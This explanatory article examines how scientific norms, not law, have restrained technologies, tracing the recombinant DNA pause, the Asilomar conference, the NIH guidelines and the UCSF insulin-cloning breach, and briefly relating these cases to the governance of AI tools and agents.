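# Technologies restrained by scientific norms rather than legal prohibition

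## What does it mean for norms rather than law to restrain a technology?

Norms restrain a technology when the people able to develop it hold back because their own community expects them to, while the law forbids the work only weakly or not at all. In the best-known case, molecular biologists suspended some of their genetic experiments in 1974 until they could judge the dangers. Scientists have also mostly avoided cloning people and making heritable changes to human genes. The most famous exception came in 2018, when the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of children whose genes he had edited.

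A norm is a shared expectation about what members of a community must not do, enforced by conscience, reputation and exclusion rather than by courts. A breach is any act that violates the norm, even if no one finds out. Much of a norm's force comes from gatekeepers: the funders, journals, universities, suppliers and clinics whose refusal can stop a project. A norm may also have a legal backstop, which can be a law, a funding rule, or a credible threat that legislators will step in if scientists violate the norm.

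### Genes, clones and inherited changes

Recombinant DNA is DNA made by joining pieces from different organisms. Biologists usually put it into bacteria, which copy it as they multiply. Scientists call this "cloning" a gene, which is different from cloning a person. In the 1970s, they worried that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus, for example, might escape and pass those genes on.

Reproductive cloning means making a child from an embryo that carries the nuclear DNA of an existing person. Nuclear DNA is the DNA in the cell's nucleus, which contains nearly all human genes. A few dozen more are in the mitochondria, small structures outside the nucleus that a child inherits only from its mother.

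Heritable editing, also called germline editing, means changing the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos used to start a pregnancy, so that descendants can inherit the change. This excludes somatic gene therapy, such as altering a patient's blood cells to treat a disease, because the patient's children do not inherit the alteration. It also excludes laboratory research on edited embryos that are never transferred to a womb.

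### From conscience to criminal law

Restraint can rest on anything from one person's scruples to the threat of prison. *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a 1997 paper by Robert Cook-Deegan for the US National Bioethics Advisory Commission, recounts the history of several cases along this range.

An abandoned experiment illustrates the private end of the range. In 1970 Paul Berg, a molecular biologist at Stanford, suggested that his graduate student Janet Mertz splice DNA from a monkey virus to DNA from a virus that infects bacteria, and put the result into bacteria. Mertz described the plan at a summer course in 1971. Robert Pollack, one of the instructors, was alarmed and telephoned Berg to argue against it, and Berg and Mertz dropped the idea. No rule or committee was involved, but it took a colleague's objection as well as individual conscience to stop the experiment.

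A professional norm can influence people whom nobody has contacted directly. For three decades, without a written rule, climate scientists treated geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet, as a subject that respectable researchers left alone. *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, a catalogue of cases by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, dates the first proposal to 1974 and the breaking of the taboo to 2006.

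Published guidelines can set out the expectation in writing. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American biomedical research, issued guidelines for recombinant DNA work in 1976. Laboratories that took federal money had to follow them as a condition of funding. Privately funded laboratories were free to ignore them, but Cook-Deegan found that they generally complied anyway.

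Research on human embryos showed how much that difference matters. In its budgets for 1996 and 1997, Congress barred the NIH from paying for work that created or destroyed embryos for research, but it did not bar the work itself. Such a condition restrains only people who want the money, and research on in vitro fertilisation had already moved to private centres funded by clinical fees and donations. Congress's own technology office had observed in 1988 that the government, by refusing to pay, had given up its most direct means of influencing what those centres did.

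Licences and criminal bans apply to everyone within a country's borders. Under British law in 1997, a public authority licensed embryo research but could not license genetic changes to germline cells. Germany made such changes a crime.

### A moratorium, or a ban under another name

Cook-Deegan wrote while the commission was considering what to advise about cloning people, and many politicians and scientists were calling for a moratorium. He thought they were using the word for two different things. A true moratorium suspends an activity until some further analysis or decision is complete, and his classic example is the pause in recombinant DNA experiments while scientists worked out safe practices. Other people used the word to mean "a ban I don't want to call a ban", while pretending it would soon end.

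Calling a restraint a moratorium or a ban does not settle which it is, and one can turn into the other without anyone deciding that it should, as happened with fetal research in the United States. In 1974 Congress halted most federally supported research on living human fetuses until a national commission had reported. The commission reported, regulations followed, and a new Ethics Advisory Board was to consider riskier proposals case by case. Up to this point, the halt was a moratorium. Then the board lost its budget and ceased to exist in 1980, but the regulations still required its approval, so the research stayed blocked. People called this a "de facto moratorium", but Cook-Deegan says it was a ban. In 1985 Congress imposed a new suspension, which was to last until a congressional ethics committee had commented. That committee lost its funding in 1989 without having issued a report, and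 the suspension continued until 1993.

Scientists are more likely to respect a moratorium if it is clear what would end it and someone is working on that, because agreeing to wait for an answer means giving up much less than agreeing never to proceed. Cook-Deegan compared the recombinant DNA pause to racing drivers holding their positions under a caution flag, and doubted that they would have accepted a permanent limit on their engines.

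The wording of a restraint also affects how easily it can be changed. The NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee stated that it would "not at present" entertain proposals for germline changes. A pressure group had urged an outright ban in 1985, but the committee's working group on gene therapy deliberately kept the softer phrase. Ten years later came a proposal few people had foreseen, to help women whose mitochondria carry disease-causing mutations by moving the nucleus of the woman's egg into a donor's egg whose own nucleus had been removed. Any daughter born this way would pass the donor's mitochondria to her own children, so the change is inherited even though the procedure involves no gene splicing. The American committee could have allowed the procedure by announcing a change of policy, whereas in Germany it was very probably a crime, and only parliament could change that.

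Cook-Deegan took this as an argument for review by committee and against early statutes. The argument is fair but incomplete. If a committee can change a limit with an announcement, an ambitious researcher can hope that it will, and his example does not show how often that hope leads to a breach.

### When a norm deserves the credit

Most technologies that do not exist are absent mainly for reasons other than norms. Crediting a norm with restraining a technology requires showing that the work was feasible, someone stood to gain from it, and law did not already prevent it.

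Heritable genetic change in humans failed the feasibility test for years. Biologists of the 1980s could alter the germline of animals, but the methods often failed to produce the intended change and always risked producing malformed offspring. Nobody could have used them responsibly on people. Several countries banned the practice anyway, but according to Cook-Deegan those bans were "largely academic" until the mitochondrial proposal. A promise not to use a technique may matter once the technique improves, but the years before then are not evidence of restraint.

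Matthijs Maas describes the opposite mistake in *Paths Untaken* (2022), a Verfassungsblog essay on the history of technological restraint. People looking back at an unbuilt technology tend to assume that it would never have worked and that its developers knew this. They are sometimes right, but he argues that in other cases the developers stopped because of risks, treaty commitments, international standing or public pressure, and people later attribute the decision to technical problems. Successful restraint leaves little evidence, so the historical record probably understates it. Feasibility therefore has to be judged by what informed people believed at the time, which takes some research to establish.

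In 1997, human cloning seemed to offer little gain. Cook-Deegan could find no pressing clinical or practical reason to do it, and suggested that the main effect of a moratorium might be to frustrate "an egocentric billionaire". If hardly anyone wants a technology, its absence is weak evidence of a strong norm against it.

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which an actor could have expected to capture substantial value from a technology, but passed it up because of concerns about harms that would not fall directly on that actor. A technology can be very valuable to the world without tempting anyone to build it, if the companies and laboratories able to do so would capture little of that value.

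The project's own cases show how hard it is to measure the temptation a norm has overcome. In *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* (AI Impacts, 2023), Rick Korzekwa drew lessons from three of them. Geoengineering might bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year at a thousandth of the cost, but those benefits would be spread across the planet. Much of the value of nuclear power lies in cleaner air, which utilities cannot charge for. Challenge trials, in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine, might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives. But it is not clear that Pfizer or Moderna would have earned much more, since demand for vaccines was not changing that quickly. Korzekwa concedes that this uncertainty about who would have collected the money is the biggest reason to doubt that his cases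 show strong resistance to temptation. He is right, because a norm has to overcome only the sum that a particular actor turned down, which is smaller than the trillions that society went without.

The other half of the definition excludes self-protection. A laboratory needs no norm to stop work that might make its own staff ill. The recombinant DNA pause is a mixed case because the feared infections threatened researchers as well as the public.

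AI Impacts' catalogue of resisted temptations includes cases where the law restrained a technology. It lists Italy's refusal of nuclear power, for example, although AI Impacts itself describes the means as legislation banning all nuclear power. Italy therefore does not show what norms can do without law. Public feeling may well have produced the statute, but once it existed, Italian utilities were bound by it whatever their own views.

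Few cases are clear-cut. Korzekwa asks what would have happened to a drug company that infected volunteers in defiance of regulators and medical ethics, and guesses that it would have lost its standing in medicine and perhaps its existence, a heavier penalty than any fine. If so, a norm was enforcing the regulations. Law can also influence norms. Scientists who followed the NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA research knew that Congress might regulate it. Two bills to do so were before Congress in early 1977, and fourteen more followed over the next few years. In another case there was neither a law nor a norm. Maas reports that investors avoided mechanised sawmills in England for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Whether norms rather than law restrained a technology is therefore often a matter of degree, and depends partly on what people thought the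 law was.

### Tools and agents

The same questions now arise about artificial intelligence, particularly AI agents, which are systems that pursue a goal over many steps and act through software tools with little human direction. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a financial analyst agent, which might query a database, fetch market data, run a calculation and email the result. A person sets the task, and the system's language model, the component that reads and produces text, determines which actions to take, how many and in what order.

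Tool AI, by contrast, answers or assists while a person chooses and carries out each consequential action. A tool might run the same calculation, but a human analyst would read the result, decide whether to trust it, and send the email. The term goes back to a 2012 exchange between Holden Karnofsky, then best known for evaluating charities, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. LessWrong's *Tool AI* lists that exchange and later contributions to the debate.

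There is no generally accepted line between AI tools and agents. Singapore's governance framework for agentic AI, quoted in *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), acknowledges that there is no consensus on what defines an agent. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) separates two properties that are often conflated: autonomy, which is how far a system operates without its user's involvement, and agency, which is what it has the means to do. A system that can use only a calculator has little agency, even if it rarely consults anyone. A system that has many tools but stops to ask its user for feedback has more agency and less autonomy. Anthony Aguirre, a prominent advocate of tool AI, also considers how general and capable a system is. In Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, he counts even an autonomous auction-bidding bot as a tool because it is neither general nor especially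 capable. He asks that people stay centrally involved in important decisions and that any autonomous system come with a guarantee limiting what it can do.

Aguirre wants society to close the "Gates" to AI that humans could not control, and his plan goes beyond norms to include caps on computing power. Others hope that developers will keep to human-directed tools without a central prohibition. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit organisation, has published a scenario in which powerful systems "designed to assist rather than act autonomously" deliver many of the benefits that people expect from more general AI. According to a passage that one reader quoted under the announcement, nearly every expert interviewed for the project preferred such a future, at least for the near term. The same reader had run a survey on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, in which banning AI agents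 received one vote out of 39. The sample was tiny and self-selected, and the option implied a permanent ban. People can consistently favour a future of human-directed tools and oppose a ban, but they are then relying on something like a norm.

A member of the Foresight project replied that the experts had mostly seen tool AI as a temporary arrangement until society was better prepared for more general systems. In Cook-Deegan's terms, such an arrangement is a moratorium, though "better prepared" is a much vaguer condition for ending one than a set of laboratory safety rules.

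## How did biologists halt recombinant DNA experiments and then restart them?

Paul Berg's laboratory gave up a risky experiment in 1971, more than two years before anyone asked other biologists to do the same. In the meantime, gene splicing became so easy that one laboratory's caution made little difference. Berg and ten colleagues then asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments, and in February 1975 scientists at a conference in California worked out how most of those experiments could go ahead.

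### The experiment Berg's laboratory abandoned

The monkey virus that Janet Mertz planned to use was SV40. Researchers isolated it in 1960, soon found that it caused tumours in hamsters, and then discovered it in some batches of polio vaccine, which manufacturers had grown in monkey kidney cells. Many vaccine recipients had antibodies to the virus, according to Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, a history by a former director of the NIH.

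Mertz wanted to join SV40's DNA to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that copies itself inside a bacterium, and put the result into *E. coli*. She could then study the copied viral genes piece by piece. But *E. coli* also lives in the human gut, so any bacteria that escaped might spread from person to person. Robert Pollack raised this objection when he telephoned Berg on 28 June 1971, and he later described such research as being in a "pre-Hiroshima condition".

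Berg was indignant at first. In the Science History Institute's podcast *Science, Interrupted* (2025), Mertz recalls him asking who "this kook" was. Berg then asked other people what they thought, including the Stanford geneticist Joshua Lederberg, and visited an NIH building dedicated to scientists who had caught fatal diseases at work. Nobody had data showing that the experiment would hurt anyone, but Berg could not convince himself that it was free of risk. He would have accepted the risk for himself, but he doubted that he had the right to accept it for the people who worked around him, and he suspended the work that winter.

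It is less clear who stopped first. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, cites a 1977 interview with Mertz and reports that she told Berg she would not pursue the project. She was uneasy about infection and also disliked the idea of developing genetic engineering at all. In the 2025 podcast, she remembers being distressed that other people had put a moratorium on a good project, a decision "above my pay grade". The 1977 interview deserves more weight because she gave it much closer to the events. Both memories could still be partly true, since a student can have doubts about a project and also regret losing it.

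Mertz kept making recombinant DNA in the test tube. When Berg's laboratory first joined SV40 to the plasmid, in October 1971, the procedure took six enzymes, and she doubted that any other laboratory had them all. The next year she and Ronald Davis, also at Stanford, found that the enzyme EcoRI cuts DNA so that the ends stick to one another, and a second enzyme can then seal the join. She thought a bright high-school student might manage this work, which had previously required specialists. By June 1972 she had made her SV40 plasmids this way in quantity. When someone at a meeting in August asked whether she had put them into bacteria, she said she had sterilised them in an autoclave.

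Yi thinks those molecules gave Mertz a real chance to be the first person to clone a gene. If so, she and Berg passed up an opportunity of great value to a scientist.

### From one laboratory to the whole field

In January 1973 Berg gathered virologists and other biologists at the Asilomar conference centre in California to discuss the safety of work with tumour viruses. They disagreed about how much danger was acceptable. Francis Black of Yale argued that five or ten deaths might be a small loss compared with the lives that cancer research would save. Berg replied that proceeding without trying to establish the hazards was playing Russian roulette with other people's welfare. He also had his staff's blood tested. All of them had antibodies to SV40, which meant that the virus had been getting out of the dishes and into the researchers, although none of them had fallen ill.

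By then Stanley Cohen, who worked down the hall from Berg at Stanford, and Herbert Boyer, at the University of California, San Francisco, had taken up gene splicing. In March 1973 they joined DNA from two bacterial plasmids that carried genes for antibiotic resistance, put the hybrid into *E. coli*, and found that the bacteria copied it. Their experiment involved no tumour virus, so Berg's restraint did not apply to it. John Morrow, another of Berg's students, then offered them frog DNA without telling Berg. He thought it much less likely to raise safety concerns than SV40. By October the three had shown that bacteria could copy an animal's genes.

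Boyer announced the plasmid result in June 1973 at a Gordon Conference, one of a series of specialist research meetings. Some of the younger scientists took their worries to Maxine Singer, a friend of Berg's who was chairing the meeting with Dieter Söll. The participants voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences, which advises the American government on science. In the letter, Singer and Söll warned that some hybrid molecules might endanger laboratory workers and the public, and asked for a committee to study the problem. They also published the letter in *Science*, where it reached readers who had never heard of the issue. When the Academy asked Singer for advice, she suggested Berg as the committee's chairman.

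Berg and Cohen were meanwhile receiving requests for pSC101, the only plasmid then known to work for such experiments. Berg asked callers what they planned to do with it. Some described what he called a "horror experiment", and when he questioned them further, he found they had not thought about the danger. He had been in the same position when Pollack called him in 1971. That call had been enough to stop one experiment, but by 1974 too many biologists might want to try one for anyone to call them all.

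Berg's committee met at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in April 1974. On 26 July, *Science* published the committee's appeal, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974), a letter signed by Berg, David Baltimore and nine others, including Cohen, Boyer and James Watson, a co-discoverer of DNA's structure. The signatories asked scientists worldwide to join them in deferring two types of experiment.

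- **Type 1** was the construction of plasmids that might give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that those strains did not already have. It also included plasmids with new combinations of resistance to medically useful antibiotics, unless the same combinations already occurred in nature.
- **Type 2** was the joining of DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids, or to other DNA that copies itself.

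Mertz had planned a type 2 experiment. Type 1 experiments were close to Cohen's research, since his laboratory had just moved a resistance gene from *Staphylococcus* into *E. coli*. The signers were therefore giving up experiments that some of them wanted to do.

They treated animal DNA more leniently. Because many animal cells contain sequences that also occur in tumour viruses, they wanted any plan to join animal DNA to a plasmid or bacterial virus to be "carefully weighed". They did not ask anyone to defer such work, so a biologist could repeat Morrow's frog experiment after careful thought without going against their request.

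The pause was to last until scientists had better evaluated the hazards or found adequate ways to stop the molecules spreading. The committee asked the director of the NIH to consider setting up an advisory group to oversee safety tests and write guidelines. It also called for an international meeting early the next year. The signers did not promise to end the pause at the meeting, but everyone could expect the question to come up by then. People came to call the pause a "moratorium", though the word does not appear in the letter.

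They acknowledged that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that acting on it would delay worthwhile research or perhaps end it. Some scientists thought the group should have demanded a complete ban. Others were furious that anyone would propose limits on academic freedom.

### Four days at Asilomar

The international meeting took place at Asilomar from 24 to 27 February 1975. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, gives a count of 155 participants: 83 from American institutions, 51 from institutions abroad and 21 from the press. Most of the scientists were doing or considering recombinant DNA work, or were experts in some hazard it might pose. The organisers did not seek official representatives from governments or scientific bodies. The reporters agreed to publish nothing until the meeting ended.

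Baltimore opened by excluding two subjects, the genetic engineering of human beings and the use of gene splicing for weapons. He thought the values and politics of altering people would obscure the technical discussion of biohazards. The remaining questions were whether modified organisms might escape and make someone ill, and what would prevent it.

Even that was hard to agree on. Working groups on plasmids, animal viruses, and the DNA of animals and other complex organisms had drafted proposals beforehand, and each group knew its own organisms best. Stanley Falkow, a member of the plasmid group, later complained that the strictest prohibitions fell on people who worked with microorganisms. He thought the virologists' interests had too much influence on the discussions.

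In their free time, conference participants held workshops on how to build plasmids, viruses and bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory. The organisers thought these workshops helped persuade nearly everyone to accept the final recommendations. Biologists who expected such organisms to be available soon could vote for strict rules without expecting to stop work for long.

The programme also covered ethical and legal concerns, and the lawyers who attended included Daniel Singer, Maxine Singer's husband. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a case study for a research institute concerned with risks from AI, lists the risks of legal liability and future legislation among the factors that seemed to matter. The influence of these risks is difficult to measure. Berg and colleagues credited the technical workshops with producing the agreement and did not mention the legal discussion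 as a cause.

The organisers drafted a provisional statement at the end of the third day. At the final session the participants debated it section by section, amended it, and voted by a show of hands. The overwhelming majority supported the main recommendation, that most of the research could proceed under conditions that minimised the risk. Grace reports that Watson, Cohen and Lederberg voted against the organisers' statement. Seven months earlier, Watson and Cohen had signed the letter calling for the pause, but Watson had since changed his mind.

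The participants never discussed the provisional statement's fifth section, so the conference agreed on what scientists should do without considering how to check that they did it. The organisers left the section out of the final version, partly because its proposal suited mainly American institutions, and instead sent the Academy a separate outline of possible ways to monitor compliance. But on the day the conference ended, the NIH's new advisory committee adopted the draft statement as interim rules for federally funded research.

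### How the safety scheme worked

The organising committee's final text, *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, is based on the principles that scientists should plan containment as part of every experiment and match its strength to the estimated risk. Physical containment means equipment and procedures that keep organisms in the laboratory. Biological containment means choosing organisms that would be unlikely to survive or spread if they escaped. It applies to the host, usually a bacterium, and to the vector, the plasmid or virus that carries the foreign DNA into the host.

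| Risk | Expected hazard | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Well understood and very small | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | A new kind of organism, but unlikely to be much more harmful or harder to treat | No pipetting by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that produces aerosols |
| Moderate | A significant potential for disease or ecological disruption | Gloves, air pressure that keeps organisms from drifting out, vectors and hosts that multiply poorly outside the laboratory |
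| High | Potentially severe disease or disruption | Air locks, showers on leaving, treatment of waste and exhaust air, rigorously tested vectors and hosts |

Each level includes the precautions of the levels below it. The ban on pipetting by mouth mattered because laboratory workers had commonly drawn up cultures by sucking on a glass tube, with only a cotton plug between the liquid and their lips.

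Mertz's abandoned experiment shows how the scheme worked. Under the 1974 letter she would have had to wait, because she planned to join an animal virus to a plasmid. Under the Asilomar rules, the precautions would have depended on how much of the virus she needed. To copy the whole of SV40 in *E. coli*, she would have needed a moderate-risk laboratory and a vector and host that had demonstrably little ability to grow outside it. Her ordinary plasmid and bacterium would not have qualified, and the weakened replacements were still under development in February 1975, so in practice she would still have had to wait.

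A narrower version of the experiment could have started sooner. If she had first purified one segment of SV40, worked out what it contained, and shown that it did not turn normal cells into tumour-like ones, she could have joined it to an existing plasmid in a moderate-risk laboratory. She could have moved the work to a low-risk laboratory once safer vectors and hosts became available. At each stage the rules specified what the researcher had to build or test to proceed, which gave researchers a reason to work on safety rather than argue about whether the danger was real.

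The same logic applied to other experiments. Morrow's experiment with frog DNA would have required only low-risk facilities and the safest vector and host available. Experiments with DNA from warm-blooded animals, especially primates, required moderate-risk facilities and weakened organisms because biologists thought this DNA was more likely to contain hidden viruses that could infect people.

Some experiments stayed off limits. Scientists were not to clone DNA from highly dangerous disease-causing organisms, clone DNA containing toxin genes, or grow more than ten litres of culture if the recombinant DNA could make a harmful product. The conference kept the 1974 letter's restriction on toxin genes, but it provided a way for experiments with tumour viruses to proceed and allowed some work on antibiotic resistance under moderate or high containment.

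The participants knew they were partly guessing. Biologists knew little about how long laboratory bacteria survived outside the laboratory, and less about whether foreign DNA would help or hinder them. The organisers acknowledged that molecular biologists did not usually do the experiments that would answer such questions, and would need help from specialists in infection and ecology. They called the risk levels interim assignments, to be raised or lowered with experience. This was sensible, but it made the rules depend on continuing judgements by people who wanted to do the research.

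### Did scientists keep to the pause?

As far as anyone knows, biologists complied during the voluntary phase. Cook-Deegan found no known violations, while Grace and the National Library of Medicine's archival history, *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, go further and describe compliance as universal. Cook-Deegan's wording is safer because no one was inspecting laboratories, so violations could have gone unnoticed.

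Other scientists could have found out about a breach in several ways. Anyone who wanted pSC101 had to get it from someone who had it, and Berg and Cohen were asking people what they wanted it for. Boyer's laboratory was a major source of EcoRI. The zoologist and historian Matthew Cobb says in the Science History Institute's podcast that the field was small enough for Berg and his colleagues to know basically everybody in it. Publication was an even greater obstacle to cheating, because a scientist who secretly cloned a tumour virus would gain little credit until the result appeared in print, and the paper would reveal the breach.

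None of this would reliably have caught someone who did a preliminary experiment and told nobody. When researchers in San Francisco broke the later NIH guidelines in early 1977, the press did not report it for about six months. A similar lapse in 1974, before those formal rules existed, might never have been discovered.

Still, there are good reasons to think compliance was high. The pause lasted seven months, ended with a meeting, and left scientists free to do a great deal of interesting work, including most experiments with animal DNA. Several of the people best placed to do the forbidden experiments had signed the letter themselves, so their competitors had less reason to fear being beaten to a result if they waited. The pause was a fairly easy test of scientists' willingness to hold back, because most of them gave up little by keeping the promise.

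### The people who were not invited

Much of the criticism of Asilomar concerns who decided what counted as a risk. Yi places the sociologist Sheldon Krimsky and the historian Benjamin Hurlbut among the critics who think the participants treated a social question as a technical one. In their view, the participants had a direct interest in resuming the research, defined the problem as laboratory safety, which they could claim to solve by themselves, and left out questions on which others had an equal right to speak.

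The guest list lends some support to the charge. The organisers considered inviting Ethan Signer, a biologist at MIT who had taught Mertz as an undergraduate. When they asked him about the risks of hybrid organisms, he proposed discussing eugenics and who should control the direction of research. They did not invite him. Signer belonged to a branch of Science for the People, an organisation of left-wing scientists. The branch sent the conference an open letter that compared the meeting to asking the tobacco industry to limit cigarette manufacturing.

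The exclusion was not complete. Pollack turned down his invitation and suggested Jonathan Beckwith, a Harvard geneticist and leading member of Science for the People. The organisers offered Beckwith the place, but he declined because he did not want to be the only person there who thought the work should stop altogether. A critic could fairly reply that one late invitation would hardly have changed the character of the meeting.

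Some participants also had a financial interest. In November 1974, during the pause, Stanford applied for a patent on the technique Cohen and Boyer had developed. Berg knew of the application and, in Cobb's account as Yi relays it, feared that publicity would derail the discussion of safety. Most of the field did not learn of the application until after the conference. Cohen maintained that he would not gain personally from the patent, but colleagues who did not know about it could not weigh that assurance.

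The organisers defended their narrow agenda on the grounds that it made agreement possible. Berg and colleagues wrote that they had limited attendance to allow effective discussion and the frankest possible analysis of the risks. This was a reasonable defence, because virologists and bacteriologists could reach a tolerable compromise on gloves, air pressure and weakened bacteria in four days, but would have been very unlikely to settle the ethics of altering human beings in that time. Without some agreement, the pause would have had no orderly end.

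But the biologists' agreement did not bind the people they had left out. Fredrickson describes about five years of public anger after the conference, with town meetings, hearings and lawsuits seeking to stop the research. It is unclear whether a broader meeting would have prevented some of this conflict or only started it earlier.

Historians were still correcting the conference's reputation at its fiftieth anniversary in February 2025. Cobb told the Science History Institute that people wrongly imagine scientists gathering to discuss ethics, when it was really "a technical, kind of boring discussion". In a history published that year, Yi gives more weight to money, arguing that commercial interests were already gaining influence over gene cloning while the participants concentrated on biohazards. Yi also asks why the debate had so little room for people like Mertz, who had said in her 1977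 interview that society, not scientists, should decide whether a discovery would benefit it.

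## Did the recombinant DNA rules survive competition and money?

The scientists at Asilomar agreed in February 1975 on how to work safely, but not on who would check. The NIH took on that job. Its Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) spent the rest of the year turning the conference's principles into detailed rules. Donald Fredrickson, then the NIH's director, presented the draft to a meeting of scientists and public representatives in February 1976, sent some questions back to the committee, and issued the final guidelines on 23 June.

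### A condition attached to a grant

Like the Asilomar statement, the guidelines banned some experiments and assigned the rest to levels of containment. *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, a 1983 account by Talbot, an NIH official, describes four levels of physical containment. The lowest, P1, was no stricter than an ordinary hospital microbiology laboratory. At the highest, P4, scientists worked through glove ports in airtight cabinets. The guidelines also set three levels of biological containment. The lowest required K-12, a harmless laboratory strain of *E. coli*, and the higher ones required versions of it that could not survive without laboratory-supplied nutrients, or that sunlight and bile would kill.

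The lead scientist had to supervise safety and report problems to the NIH in writing, and a biosafety committee at each university oversaw the work. Before anyone could use new plasmids and bacteria, the RAC, originally fourteen scientists, had to review and approve them, and the NIH's director had to certify them.

The rules bound the NIH's grantees. Other federal agencies that funded such research, including the National Science Foundation, adopted them too, but the rules did not bind companies.

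A funding condition falls between a norm and a statute. The guidelines were in writing, officials interpreted them, and a scientist who ignored them could lose a grant. But nobody could go to prison for breaking them, and much of their content came from the profession they restrained.

The condition was powerful because few biologists could do without federal money. In his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir of the controversy, the bioethicist LeRoy Walters, who served three terms on the RAC, notes that most funding for recombinant DNA research in the 1970s was federal. In 1986 American industry and the federal government each spent between $6 billion and $7 billion on health research, but by 1995 industry was spending $18.6 billion and the government $13.4 billion. A similar condition would then have covered a smaller share of the work.

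### Cambridge and Congress

The conference alarmed more people than it reassured. Time's *Doomsday* reports that newspapers that had paid the subject little attention suddenly ran scare headlines. Within two months Senator Edward Kennedy was holding hearings.

The best-known local opposition arose in Cambridge, Massachusetts. In 1976 the city council called for a six-month moratorium on all P3 and P4 research at Harvard and MIT and appointed a board to study the problem. The members included a nurse, a social worker, an engineer and a former mayor who owned a heating-oil business, and none of them knew anything about recombinant DNA. After more than 75 hours of testimony, they recommended in January 1977 that the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with a few additions. The council agreed the next month.

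This was a moratorium in the strict sense, because it had a question to answer and people assigned to answer it. It is also relevant to the complaint that Asilomar had left the public out, since the ordinary citizens who decided here came to much the same conclusion as the biologists. However, they had been asked about safety, the question the biologists had chosen, and not about whether anyone should be redesigning organisms at all.

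Several other towns, along with New York State and Maryland, made the NIH guidelines legally binding. No national bill ever reached the floor of either chamber of Congress, although a national law had seemed certain. In 1977, a committee of federal agencies recommended a law extending the guidelines to private industry, and Talbot counts sixteen bills introduced that year. That March, protesters at a National Academy of Sciences meeting sang "We shall not be cloned" and unfurled a banner quoting Hitler. More than 100 witnesses testified before congressional subcommittees.

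Talbot attributes this to disagreement over what the bills should contain. Cook-Deegan adds that the RAC had begun to work and had admitted nonscientists as members, while biologists increasingly agreed that the danger of an accident was low. Researchers had shown that organisms exchange genes in nature too. Scientists also lobbied hard, led by Harlyn Halvorson, a former president of the American Society for Microbiology. The first successes in gene cloning shifted attention from possible risks to obvious benefits.

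The threat of a statute was useful to the NIH while it lasted. According to Cook-Deegan, Fredrickson's attitude was that scientists who disliked the RAC should try what Congress had in mind. Scientists therefore had reasons besides conscience to follow the guidelines, since they wanted to keep their existing grants and feared legislation.

### The insulin gene in San Francisco

The cloning of the rat insulin gene at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), announced at a press conference in May 1977, was one of the successes that helped calm Congress. The laboratory directors, William Rutter and Howard Goodman, did not mention that their group had first cloned the gene in breach of the guidelines.

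The breach began as a misunderstanding. Two researchers in Herbert Boyer's UCSF laboratory had designed a plasmid, pBR322, that made cloning much easier and which they expected to be safer than its predecessors. In January 1977 the RAC gave it provisional approval but wanted more data before the NIH's director certified it. Boyer telephoned his laboratory with the news, and a colleague there told Axel Ullrich, a German researcher in Goodman's laboratory who had been in the country for six months. Ullrich did not know that approval and certification were different, and he started work. Peter Seeburg, another young UCSF researcher, used the same plasmid to clone the gene for rat growth hormone.

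The pressure to start quickly was intense. UCSF was racing Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard and another at the City of Hope Hospital, and people in such races worked around the clock. But the RAC met four times a year, and the NIH office that handled its business admitted it was "desperately understaffed".

At a laboratory meeting on 4 February, Ullrich and others learned that the plasmid, pBR322, was not certified. They made no new clones after that but kept growing and analysing the ones they had. On 1 March an NIH official told Goodman that nobody could use pBR322 yet. Rutter then telephoned DeWitt Stetten, a deputy director of the NIH, and later testified that he had meant "to convey the fact, but not to create a need to disclose". Ullrich destroyed the bacteria on 19 March. The NIH certified a less convenient plasmid, pMB9, on 18 April, and only three weeks later the group submitted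 a paper stating that it had cloned the gene in pMB9.

The university's biosafety committee heard a technician's rumour about the matter, but did not learn enough to realise that anyone had broken the rules, and did not notify the NIH. The reporter Nicholas Wade published the story in *Science* on 30 September. By then other scientists were suspicious. The Harvard Crimson reported that people in the field were asking how the Californians had finished so quickly when a Harvard group was taking considerably longer over similar experiments. A Senate hearing followed, but the university and the NIH ended their inquiries without further action.

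Cook-Deegan's description of the breach as inadvertent fits what happened in January, but not the weeks after 4 February. In 1995, a federal judge in a patent dispute between the university and the drug company Eli Lilly found that the researchers had knowingly broken the guidelines once they learned the plasmid's status. He also found that the published data came from the forbidden experiment. Gilbert, the former rival, testified as an expert that the pieces of insulin DNA in the paper started and stopped at the same points as those in Ullrich's pBR322 notes. Repeating the experiment would very probably have produced different pieces.

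By the judge's findings, money also gave the group a reason to keep using the results. Goodman had contacted Lilly on 9 March and met the biotechnology company Genentech three days later. His notes of a call to Genentech on 15 March read in part: "Lay low. Not approved. Can't apply for patent yet." The judge found that Rutter had not been candid when he told the Senate that commercial interests did not spur the work. Money did not necessarily cause the breach, since Ullrich's original mistake had a simpler explanation.

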